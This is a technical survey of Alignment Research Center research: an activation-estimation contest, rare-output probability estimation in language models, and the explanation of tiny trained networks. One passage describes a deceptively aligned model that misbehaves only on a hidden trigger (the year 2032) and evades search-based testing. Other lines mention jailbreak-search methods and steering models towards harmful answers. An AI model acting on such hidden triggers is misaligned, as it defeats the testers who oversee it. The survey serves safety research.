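Much of the public information about Phase 1 comes from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey by the contestant James Henry. He posted it on the contest forum on 13 August 2026 and extended it five days later. Henry used AI to help digest the write-ups, and the survey covers only methods that people chose to publish. One contestant counted 864 entries that had scored better than his own, nearly all of them undocumented.

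According to the survey, the contestant hyojun_kwon ran the Center's third-order algorithm at several depths. Its gain over sampling was 46-fold at 4 layers but only 1.3-fold at 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory.

We would expect a large drop if the conjecture about depth and width is right. At width 256, going from 4 layers to 32 raises L/n from 1/64 to 1/8, so the bound on the error at order 3 grows by a factor of 8³, or 512. Team Puffi, another entrant, found that the error grew with depth to the power 2.69 at order 3 and 4.13 at order 4, close to the conjectured powers of 3 and 4.

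Spending more computation doesn't improve a low-order estimate. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) reports that the Center's second-order algorithm had an average error of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ on 40 of the Phase 1 networks. Another contestant estimated the variance of a single output at about 0.04, so the algorithm was about as accurate as 650 samples, while the compute budget allowed 65,000. The algorithm used little of that budget, but running it for longer would not have changed its answer.

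To find the source of the error, Henry replaced some of the estimated statistics with their true values at every layer. He obtained the true values from at least 100 million samples per network, so he could use this method only for diagnosis, not as a contest entry.

| True values supplied at each layer | Error at layer 32 (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---:|
| None | 60 |
| Covariances only | 100 |
| Means only | 1.6 |
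| Means and covariances | 1.2 |

The last row shows that a single second-order step is fairly accurate when it starts from the right means and covariances. Over 32 steps, the error becomes about 50 times as large. Henry concluded that the way errors accumulate from layer to layer was a larger problem than the algorithm's lack of higher cumulants, which was the first explanation he had considered.

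Most of that accumulation is in the means. According to the survey, hyojun_kwon found that an error in a layer's mean carries over to the next layer at almost exactly its full size, and each layer adds a new error. Correcting the covariances alone made the estimates worse, apparently because errors in the covariances had partly cancelled errors in the means.

This cancellation makes the algorithm hard to repair. Henry used the true third and fourth cumulants to work out corrections that reduced the single-step error in the mean by a factor of about 180. But applying them at every layer raised the final error from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵.

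He had more success fitting the corrections to the errors the algorithm made as it ran. He fitted 512 coefficients on 40 networks, one layer at a time, with the corrections to earlier layers already in place. This reduced the error about eightfold, to 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, still several times that of his own sampling entry. The repaired algorithm also relied on samples, because it estimated higher cumulants by running the network on 4,096 inputs. The randomness of those inputs caused about half of its remaining error.

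### Better sampling, and hybrids

Some of the strongest documented entries sampled more carefully. As in the small network, a program can handle the length of the input vector exactly, so it needs to average only over directions.

skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, chose the directions by a mathematical construction instead of at random. There are 129 sets, each with 256 directions at right angles to one another, and each direction comes with its opposite, for a total of 66,048. Any two directions from different sets have a dot product of 1/16 or −1/16, which spreads them very evenly. The entry had an error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the contest's sampling reference. It also used less than the full budget, which brought its gain to 4.2-fold.

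At least four teams used the same construction. It is not mechanistic in the Center's sense, because the directions don't depend on the network's weights and the method assumes that the inputs it runs are typical of the rest. There is probably little left to gain from choosing directions without using the weights. According to jamesrahenry, a contestant gave a computer-assisted proof that no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions could do more than about 0.02% better. The proof applies only to average performance in the limit of infinitely wide networks, and only to rules that give no direction a negative weight. One way to get past this bound is to use the weights of the particular network.

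A rough propagation of means and variances can show where samples would be wasted. If the mean input to a ReLU is more than three standard deviations below zero, the output is almost always zero, and a program can skip that neuron. If the mean is more than three standard deviations above zero, the ReLU almost never changes its input, and the program can treat the neuron as linear. Several teams saved computation this way, but a program can easily skip too many neurons. One contestant dropped neurons that were rarely active in a trial of 1,024 inputs, and found that a slightly stricter cutoff doubled the error while making the network only about 7% narrower.

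Propagation can also correct a sampled estimate. Suppose a neuron in layer 9 has a sampled average of 0.52, but an accurate calculation from the weights gives 0.50. The sampled average is 0.02 too high. If we can work out how an error at layer 9 affects the final layer, we can subtract most of that effect from the final estimate. Statisticians call this a control variate.

Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, combined this correction with evenly spread directions and scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better than ordinary sampling. The correction accounted for only a small part of the gain. It reduced the error by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 26.3%) and improved the estimate on 34 of 50 networks.

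The choice of layer involves a trade-off. A sampling error at a later layer is a better guide to the error in the final answer, but the calculation from the weights is less accurate there. A perfect reference just before the last layer would improve the result 110-fold by hyojun_kwon's estimate, but a correction at layer 6 with the available references improved it about 2.4-fold.

Replacing samples with propagation at the end of the network worked less well. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes an entry that sampled through the first 31 layers and calculated the last one analytically. An entry of this design scored 4.98 × 10⁻⁷ according to the survey, a gain of only 1.3-fold. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026) describes an entry with a larger error, 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, but a better score, because it used only about 11% of the budget.

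Team Puffi also submitted an estimator that it describes as mechanistic (*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*). The estimator adds a compressed approximation of the fourth cumulant to the Center's third-order algorithm, with some coefficients fitted to data. In the team's tests, this addition reduced the error at layer 32 by 77%. It was the clearest improvement to propagation itself in the survey, but the entry still scored worse than ordinary sampling.

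The table compares public scores from Phase 1. The gains are relative to the contest's sampling reference.

| Entry | Score (× 10⁻⁷) | Gain over sampling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Team Puffi, mechanistic | 16.5 | 0.4 |
| Henry, propagation with fitted corrections | 10.0 | 0.6 |
| Sampling reference | 6.5 | 1 |
| Sampling for 31 layers, then propagation | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* | 2.9 | 2.2 |
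| skye_nygaard, evenly spread directions | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Team Puffi, hybrid | 0.9 | 7 |
| Top of the public leaderboard, method unpublished | 0.2 | 35 |

Phase 1 does not refute the matching sampling principle, but none of its documented mechanistic entries matched sampling on networks with random weights, the starting case for the whole programme.

### Wider and shallower networks in Phase 2

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. The ratio of layers to width fell to 1/64, the same as in the 4-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues had found gains of 10- to 100-fold. The prizes rose to $100,000. The new rules also required every calculation to go through flopscope. In Phase 1, a program could use other software, but the time it took counted against it.

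Propagation did far better on these networks. In September, *Everything we tried*, by a contestant called 504aldo, described a third-order estimator that was then in about tenth place. Its error was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ with a quarter of the budget. Ordinary sampling with the whole budget has an error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so for the same budget the estimator's error was about 200 times smaller.

The Center's third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget, so the contestant first had to make it more efficient. Every ReLU layer adds its own departure from a Gaussian, and the algorithm has to carry each of these contributions through all the later layers. Rearranging the algebra reduced the number of large matrix multiplications needed to carry a contribution through one layer from about seven to four, without changing the result. Far fewer numbers were enough to describe contributions from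 much earlier layers, which made it possible to reduce the computation further.

The largest improvement in accuracy after that came from the fourth cumulant. Calculating the relevant part in full took too much computation, but most of it was nearly proportional to the covariance. The contestant therefore approximated it by multiplying the covariance by one fitted number per layer, which halved the error without adding computation. The contestant doesn't know why this works. The 16 fitted numbers came from eight of the contest's public networks, so this part of the estimate relies on a pattern observed in other random networks, not on a derivation from the weights.

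Fitted constants can count against an entry for the contest's other kind of prize, which the Alignment Research Center awards for the most useful algorithmic idea. *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* states that the Center is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by AI. AI wrote all of 504aldo's code, but the contestant chose the directions to explore and published a detailed account of the method, including 25 failed ideas.

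One of those failures was an attempt to combine propagation with samples. On these networks, making sampling accurate enough to correct the third-order estimate took too much compute. Sampling could still improve less accurate forms of propagation. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that weighted second-order propagation at 75% and sampling at 25%, and scored about 25% better than the baseline. Blending helps because the two methods make unrelated errors. If propagation has a squared error of 4 and sampling has 12, a 75:25 blend has a squared error of 0.75² × 4 + 0.25² × 12 = 3, which is lower than either.

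The leading entries in September had slightly smaller errors than 504aldo's and used only about 15% of the budget, so their gain over sampling was more than 400-fold. The entrants had not explained how these entries worked, so we cannot tell from the scores alone whether they were mechanistic.

### Official results

AIcrowd closed Phase 2 on 17 October 2026, and a contestant wrote on its forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November. Web searches turn up no official results for either phase. When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on networks that contestants had not seen, and the prizes depend on those private tests.

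The final rankings could differ a good deal from the public ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (2026), a contestant noticed that one entry used the same number of FLOPs on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones, which suggests that its program treated the public networks specially. Another contestant disclosed that one of his best public scores depended on a bug that undercounted FLOPs. In August, the two highest-ranked Phase 1 entries disappeared from the public leaderboard. Their errors were smaller than any published method could explain. The entry that then took first place had a gain of about 35-fold, also without a published explanation.

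## Estimating rare events

The contest scored estimates of a neuron's average output, which sampling can measure fairly well. The Center is more interested in events so rare that sampling usually finds none.

Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 500,000 and there is time for N = 5,695 runs. About 99% of the time, the event never occurs in those runs and the estimate is zero. Otherwise it usually occurs once, and the estimate is 1/5,695, about 88 times too high. The root mean squared error is more than nine times the true probability, so it would be more accurate to skip the runs and always answer zero. Zero is also the more accurate answer for any other event with a probability below 1/N.

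Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when the property is too rare to measure by random sampling. The model's inputs are drawn from a formally specified distribution.

### Rare tokens in small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Hilton tested four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Given any string of tokens, these models compute a score, called a logit, for each of the 48,262 tokens in their vocabulary and output the token with the highest logit. The rare event is the model outputting a particular target token, such as "tree".

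Wu and Hilton drew inputs from eight distributions in which each token is independent of the others. One consists of English words, another of hexadecimal characters, and a third of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. They ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution to measure the true probabilities. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs. The rarest targets appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, so their measured probabilities are uncertain by about half.

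### Searching for inputs that produce the target

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more likely, and corrects for this by weighting each input that triggers the event. If such an input x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, it counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average over all runs is then correct in expectation, provided the new distribution can produce every input that triggers the event.

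For example, a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 5 with a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If we draw from a Gaussian centred on 5 instead, about half the draws exceed 5. A draw at exactly 5 gets a weight of e^(−12.5), or 0.0000037, and draws further out get smaller weights. A thousand draws give the probability to within about 8%, while ordinary sampling would need about 600 million for the same accuracy.

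With a language model, it is harder to know which inputs to favour. Both of Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the target's logit.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes how often each token appears at each position. It multiplies the token's original probability by exp(s/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The score s estimates how much the token raises the target's logit, and T is an adjustable setting. When T is 1, raising a token's score by 3 makes it about 20 times as common relative to the others. The right scores depend on which inputs are common, and vice versa, so the method updates the scores after each of 256 batches of inputs.

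ITGIS can miss triggers that depend on combinations of tokens, such as the last two being the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) handles these by taking a random walk through complete inputs. At each step, it picks a position at random, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to p(x)·exp(logit/T), where "logit" is the target token's logit. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal method from a technique for finding jailbreak prompts for language models.

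### Extrapolating from internal values

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its activations, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. It doesn't need any input that produces the target.

The simple version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), models the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit as Gaussian. If the gap has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, the target has the highest logit only when the gap falls to zero, six standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula, with constants fitted to the true probabilities.

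Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the 512 numbers that the model's last matrix turns into logits. It changes coordinates so that these numbers are uncorrelated, then splits each input's vector of numbers into a part *a* along one chosen direction and a remainder *b*. If *a* and *b* are independent, any *a* could occur with any *b*, so 65,536 inputs provide about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the fraction of these combinations that would produce the target. For each *b*, the values of *a* that produce the target form a single interval, so the method can sort the *a*'s and count the combinations without checking each one.

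QLD gains most when *a* and *b* contribute equally to the event. In an idealised Gaussian case, detecting an event of probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 32,000 inputs (the square root of a billion) if they contribute equally, and about 100,000 if one contributes twice as much as the other. If only *a* contributes, QLD is no better than ordinary sampling.

### Importance sampling wins on trained models

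Wu and Hilton's scoring formula is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An exact estimate scores 0, an estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The formula is undefined for an estimate of zero, which several methods often returned. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities with the token being scored left out. The table shows the average scores, with the best constant guess used in place of ordinary sampling.

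| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

ITGIS was best on the smallest model and MHIS on the other two. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Even the best estimates were rough. On the four-layer model, MHIS was typically wrong by a factor of about 5, QLD by about 9 and the constant guess by about 14. The ranking also varied between distributions. On Spanish text, for example, QLD beat MHIS on all three models.

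QLD became more accurate with more samples, but its accuracy levelled off below that of the importance-sampling methods. Wu and Hilton conclude that QLD's main weakness is the assumption that *a* and *b* are independent.

The importance-sampling methods use gradients from inside the model, but they are not mechanistic, because they still estimate the probability from a sample of inputs, corrected for how the sample was chosen. If the search misses an important group of triggers, the estimate will be too low, and there may be no sign of the error.

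Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that is easy to compute but that nobody knows how to reverse. Searching for an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Hilton thinks a deceptively aligned model could also be hard to trigger by searching. If the model misbehaves only when its input shows that the year is 2032, a tester might have to write newspaper articles from that year without any inconsistency that the model would detect.

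QLD doesn't have to find triggers, but it is only partly mechanistic. It presumes that *a* and *b* are independent, which is the kind of reasoning the Center wants, but it uses sampled inputs to estimate how each one varies. It also uses only the last hidden layer. Hilton hopes that future methods will make much more use of earlier layers.

The experiment is also very different from the failures that worry the Center. If a single token were dangerous, developers could just filter it out. Real failures are more likely to involve long passages of text or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton point out that a formal definition can still cover fairly complicated behaviour. For example, one could define "the model writes buggy code" as GPT-4 outputting "yes" when asked if the code has bugs.

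### The tails of random networks

A mechanistic method did much better on random MLPs. Wu and colleagues used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input z is above 3 and 0 otherwise. They used third-order cumulant propagation to estimate the probability that z exceeds 3, which took about as many FLOPs as 5,695 samples.

For probabilities 100 times below 1/N, or about 1 in 570,000, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%, whereas for ordinary sampling it would be about 1,000%. Hilton says more cautiously in his summary of the work that the algorithm "sometimes" gets below 30%. The algorithm outperformed every other method in the comparison until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below 1/N, roughly 1 in 57 million. Beyond that, no method did much better than estimating zero.

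Two of the other methods estimated the distribution of z from samples and extrapolated to its tail. The one that estimated the mean, variance and third cumulant did better than the one that assumed a Gaussian, but worse than cumulant propagation. This suggests that the third cumulant matters and that propagation estimates it more accurately than sampling does.

A small third cumulant can have a large effect on the tail. A Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. A third cumulant of 0.3, which makes the distribution slightly lopsided, raises the estimate to about 0.0031. For a threshold of 5, the same correction makes the estimate about seven times as large. The corrections that a third-order method leaves out also matter more further into the tail, which may be why the advantage disappears.

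This result shows that a method based on a presumption of independence can estimate probabilities well into the tail when the weights are random. It doesn't show that mechanistic methods beat importance sampling on random networks, because Wu and colleagues did not test importance sampling. Training can create structure that breaks the presumption of independence. According to Hilton, particular higher-order departures from a Gaussian can become much more important in a trained network, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track.

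The language-model test also covered a harder range, with target probabilities as small as about 15,000 times less than 1/N. On random networks, cumulant propagation lost its advantage before probabilities became that small.

### Later work on language models

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the curve Wu and Hilton fitted before scoring can only be fitted with the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They repeated the test on the raw estimates, using a new scoring rule that gives a large but finite penalty to an estimate of zero. They also fixed a bug in the QLD code, which improved the method's results.

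They added their own method, GA-AMLS, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 sets of values from the model's last hidden layer and measures how close each comes to producing the target. It keeps the closest 40%, copies them to restore the original number, and randomly changes the copies while keeping each at least as close to the target as the furthest set it kept. It repeats this with a stricter limit each round until the remaining sets produce the target. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If every round keeps 40%, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

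The table shows average losses under a version of the scoring rule that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally. An estimate ten times too high or too low gives a loss of about 3, and an estimate of zero for an event of probability 10⁻⁶ gives a loss of about 1,000.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
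| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Importance sampling now ranks last, largely because it so often returns zero. Wu and Hilton's scores measure how much information the estimates contain after calibration, while Parulekar and Liu's measure how far the raw estimates can be trusted. For an unknown risk, only the raw estimates would be available.

The choice between QLD and GA-AMLS depends on which errors matter more. QLD tends to overestimate the rarest events, so it does better when the scoring rule penalises underestimates heavily. GA-AMLS is less biased overall, but its errors vary more from one token to another.

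GA-AMLS also uses far more computation. On the two-layer model, it took about 400 seconds per target token, compared with 132 for MHIS and about 1 for QLD, excluding the time to prepare the shared samples. The same number of FLOPs would allow more than seven million ordinary runs, enough to see an event of probability 10⁻⁶ several times. The results therefore don't show that GA-AMLS beats sampling across the whole range when both use the same amount of computation. The method also isn't mechanistic, since it fits its approximation of the last hidden layer to 65,536 sampled inputs. Some of the internal values it reaches may not correspond to any real text.

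Other researchers study more than single tokens. According to Parulekar and Liu, Jones and colleagues (2025) use results from small test sets to forecast how often rare behaviour will appear once a model is widely used. Dorman and colleagues (2026) study rare passages of generated text by taking random walks through whole passages.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a harmful answer. For some prompts, a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more attempts. They use steering to make versions of the model that give harmful answers more often, sample from those versions, and reweight the samples to match the original model. This is still importance sampling, but it takes far fewer samples than running the original model repeatedly.

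## Explaining small trained networks

Networks with random weights lack the structure that training creates. To study that structure in a simple form, researchers at the Alignment Research Center trained very small networks on puzzles and tried to explain them completely. *AlgZoo* describes these networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all of them weights. The largest one that the Center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

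### Four tasks and two architectures

*candle-mi 0.1.8*, a software library from outside the Center, lists AlgZoo's four tasks and the networks' designs. In three of the tasks, the network reads a list of numbers and has to output the position of the second-largest number, the position of the median, or the median itself. In the fourth, it reads a permutation, a rule that sends each position in a list to a position, with no two going to the same place. It has to find the length of the longest cycle. If 1 goes to 2, 2 to 3, 3 back to 1, and 4 stays put, the longest cycle has length 3.

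The permutation task uses a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP. The other three use a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads one number at a time and keeps a short list of values, called the hidden state, that it updates after each number:

new h = ReLU(W·h + u·x)

Here x is the number just read, h is the hidden state, which starts at zero, and W and u are weights that are the same at every step. In the second-largest task, a third set of weights turns the final hidden state into one score for each position, and the network outputs the position with the highest score.

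The Center has spent by far the most time on this task. It uses M(d,n) to denote a network with d hidden neurons that reads n numbers, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The table shows the three networks in its case study and the accuracy of the versions that the researchers built by hand after studying them.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
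| M(2,2) | 10 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| M(4,3) | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| M(16,10) | 432 | 95.3% | 99% |

The Center thinks researchers who want a complete understanding of neural networks have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Some researchers have tried to explain small networks fully, including some that check whether brackets balance and some that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The Center still doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding AlgZoo. Language models can do these tasks easily, so a complete explanation of one would have to cover computations at least this complicated.

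### Counting surprise in bits

For the Center, explaining a trained network means producing a good mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs. Poor estimates are easy to produce. For example, M(16,10) chooses between ten positions, so we might estimate its accuracy as 10% before looking at the weights. This estimate is mechanistic but wrong by 85 percentage points.

The Center has two yardsticks for judging an estimate. The practical one is mean squared error against compute, the same comparison with sampling that Wu and colleagues used for random MLPs. The other, surprise accounting, is for deciding whether an explanation is complete. The Alignment Research Center introduced it in 2024 with the formula

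total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit and a one-in-1,024 event has ten. The first term counts how often something in the explanation happened to work out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the phenomenon still is given the explanation.

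The 2024 post gives the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Two halves of the circuit each process all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. If each output were a coin flip, this would be 256 bits of surprise.

Someone might first notice that the last gate is an OR. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. With random inputs, an OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE output now has a surprise of only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

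The NOT gates also follow a pattern. At each of the circuit's eight inputs, exactly one half of the circuit has a NOT gate. At every later connection, either both halves have one or neither does. Checking this takes 15 bits, one for each pair of matching connections. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, but this effect halves at each layer of gates as long as the AND and OR gates seem random. By the last gate, the correlation is only −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. The resulting saving barely offsets the 15 bits used to check the pattern.

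The last pattern makes the earlier one much more useful. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. The second half therefore always computes the opposite of the first, so an OR of the two halves is always true. Checking the seven pairs of gates takes seven bits.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
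| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The last gate and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The Center could be confident there was nothing more to find, because it had built the circuit by choosing one half at random and adding a negated copy. For a trained network, it compares the total surprise with how much optimisation training applied. For example, choosing the best of 1,024 random candidates applies ten bits of optimisation. If the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and the Center calls this a full understanding.

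A full explanation doesn't have to be elegant. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, a table of those facts is good enough, provided no other explanation has a lower total.

### M(2,2): two neurons and two numbers

The hand-built version of M(2,2) uses two neurons to find the smaller, and therefore second-largest, of two numbers a and b. After the network reads a, the neurons hold ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a), whose difference is a. After it reads b, they hold ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which is b − a, and the score for the second position is a − b, so the position of the smaller number gets the higher score.

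After a rescaling that doesn't affect its answers, the trained network has weights with the same signs but less tidy sizes. The score for the second position minus the score for the first is p·a − q·b, where p and q are positive. Their values depend on which ReLUs are active, and this divides the possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, comparing p and q is enough to show that the network is right.

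The other two regions surround the line a = b, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. In both, p and q differ by only about one part in 2,048, so the network's answer changes along a line tilted about 1/4,096 of a radian from a = b. The network is wrong on inputs in the two thin wedges between these lines. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the wedges together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

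The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas the Center estimates that sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for the same accuracy. The explanation's total surprise is about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for comparing p and q in the four easier regions;
- 22 bits for finding that p and q nearly match in the other two, at 11 bits each.

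The Center thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make p and q nearly equal. It is therefore fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding. However, the four comparisons in the second item follow from the checks in the first, so one could argue for 36 bits instead of 40.

### M(4,3): using symmetry to save work

Checking every region soon becomes impractical. M(2,2) applies ReLU 4 times, M(4,3) 12 times, and M(16,10) 160 times. The number of regions grows exponentially as the network processes more numbers, and each check adds to the surprise. The total surprise would eventually far exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, and training can't have applied more optimisation than that. The computation would also take much longer than sampling.

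For M(4,3), the researchers reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries in the weights. The hand-built M(2,2) has an exact symmetry. If both inputs change sign, the two neurons swap values and the scores change sign too. The correct answer also switches position, so checking the network on an input also checks it on that input's negative.

The Center made two estimates of M(4,3)'s accuracy, which use different symmetries and amounts of compute. It found it could roughly match sampling. An estimate for one network might be right by luck, so the researchers added random noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many noisy copies. The Center thinks it more or less fully understands M(4,3), but is less sure of this than for M(2,2).

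### M(16,10): part of an algorithm

M(16,10) has too many regions for this approach, so the researchers looked for groups of neurons with a recognisable function. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost no input from the other 14. At each step, neuron 2 is set to the sum of the previous values of neurons 2 and 4, and neuron 4 is set to the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. The two neurons' new sum is therefore the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative.

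Neurons 6 and 7 use these values. Neuron 7 records how much the largest number so far exceeds the latest one. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest. The table shows all four neurons as the network reads 1, 3 and 2, ignoring the small stray weights.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
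| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the last step, neuron 7 is positive, so some earlier number is larger than 2. Neuron 6 is zero, so no number is larger than 2 once the 3 is left out. The 3 is therefore the largest number and the 2 is the second-largest. Neuron 1 combines the other four in a similar way to leave out the number two places before the latest.

A network could solve the whole task by computing, for each of the ten positions, the largest of the other nine numbers. The Center built one that works this way. It is 99% accurate, but it needs 22 hidden neurons, and the trained network has only 16.

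### Why a recognisable algorithm is not enough

Part of the trained network runs an algorithm that a person can follow, which many interpretability researchers would count as substantial progress. This finding does not yet meet the Center's standard for an explanation, because it doesn't predict how often the network is wrong.

If we used the hand-built network's 99% accuracy to estimate the trained network's accuracy, the estimate would be 3.7 percentage points too high, which is about the typical error of sampling with 33 runs. The estimate would also stay at 99% if noise added to the trained network's weights made that network much less accurate. An explanation has to account for the 4.7% of inputs on which the trained network fails, and for how this failure rate changes when the weights change.

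The analysis of M(16,10) falls far short of this. It covers five neurons with few strong connections, while most of the other 11 have many. The researchers have not matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. They also treated small weights as zero without working out the resulting error, which is larger for more complicated neurons.

The Center has challenged outsiders to find a mechanistic method that matches the accuracy of sampling on this network with the same amount of compute. One run takes roughly 6,000 FLOPs, so 10,000 runs take about 60 million, a fraction of a second on a laptop, and give a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. The method would have to do as well on average over noisy copies of the network, or preferably over networks trained from different random starts. The Center says it would consider this a major research breakthrough. It expects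 a solution to combine studying individual neurons with using symmetries, and to be carried out mostly by an algorithm.

### Later attempts on M(16,10)

Several readers tried to explain the network in the comments under *AlgZoo*. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found a formula that accounted for about 99% of the variation in their values. The formula used the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The reader had fitted it to recorded values and only partly understood how the weights produced it. The analysis left most of the network unexamined and gave no estimate of accuracy.

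When Martin Keane set all but the two largest input numbers to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. The errors therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers. This would be a natural starting point for estimating the error rate, but it also shows the limits of explaining the network by the two largest numbers alone, since that explanation predicts no errors.

Keane then described how the network encodes position. Its hidden state moves along a spiral, and the angle it has reached indicates where a number appeared. A second signal, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Another commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

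In reply, Keane worked out which ReLUs are active at each step. With that pattern fixed, the network's later steps reduce to a single matrix for each pair of positions. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores. Keane was unsure whether this analysis met the request. It describes the network more compactly but doesn't estimate how often the network fails.

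In an August 2026 comment under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still called explaining the AlgZoo networks a "huge milestone". He doubted that any existing interpretability method could handle them. He also said the Center's definition of "explain" was precise enough to make it obvious that its own work was unfinished.

A reader replied that a tool called ATLAS had already solved the problem, and posted an AI-written summary. According to the summary, ATLAS computes the accuracy of all three networks from their weights. The reported error rate of 1 in 12,915 for M(2,2) and accuracy of 98.455% for M(4,3) fit the Center's figures. M(16,10) reportedly errs only when two numbers next to each other in size are too close for the network to separate. Its reported accuracy is 0.953019, exactly the same as the summary's sampled figure.

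This exact match is a reason for caution. Even a billion runs leave a typical sampling error of about 0.000007, so a calculation that didn't use the samples would normally differ from the sampled estimate. The match suggests that both figures came from the same sampled inputs. If so, ATLAS may have sorted the observed errors by type, and the errors of each type would add up to the right total whether or not anyone understood the network.

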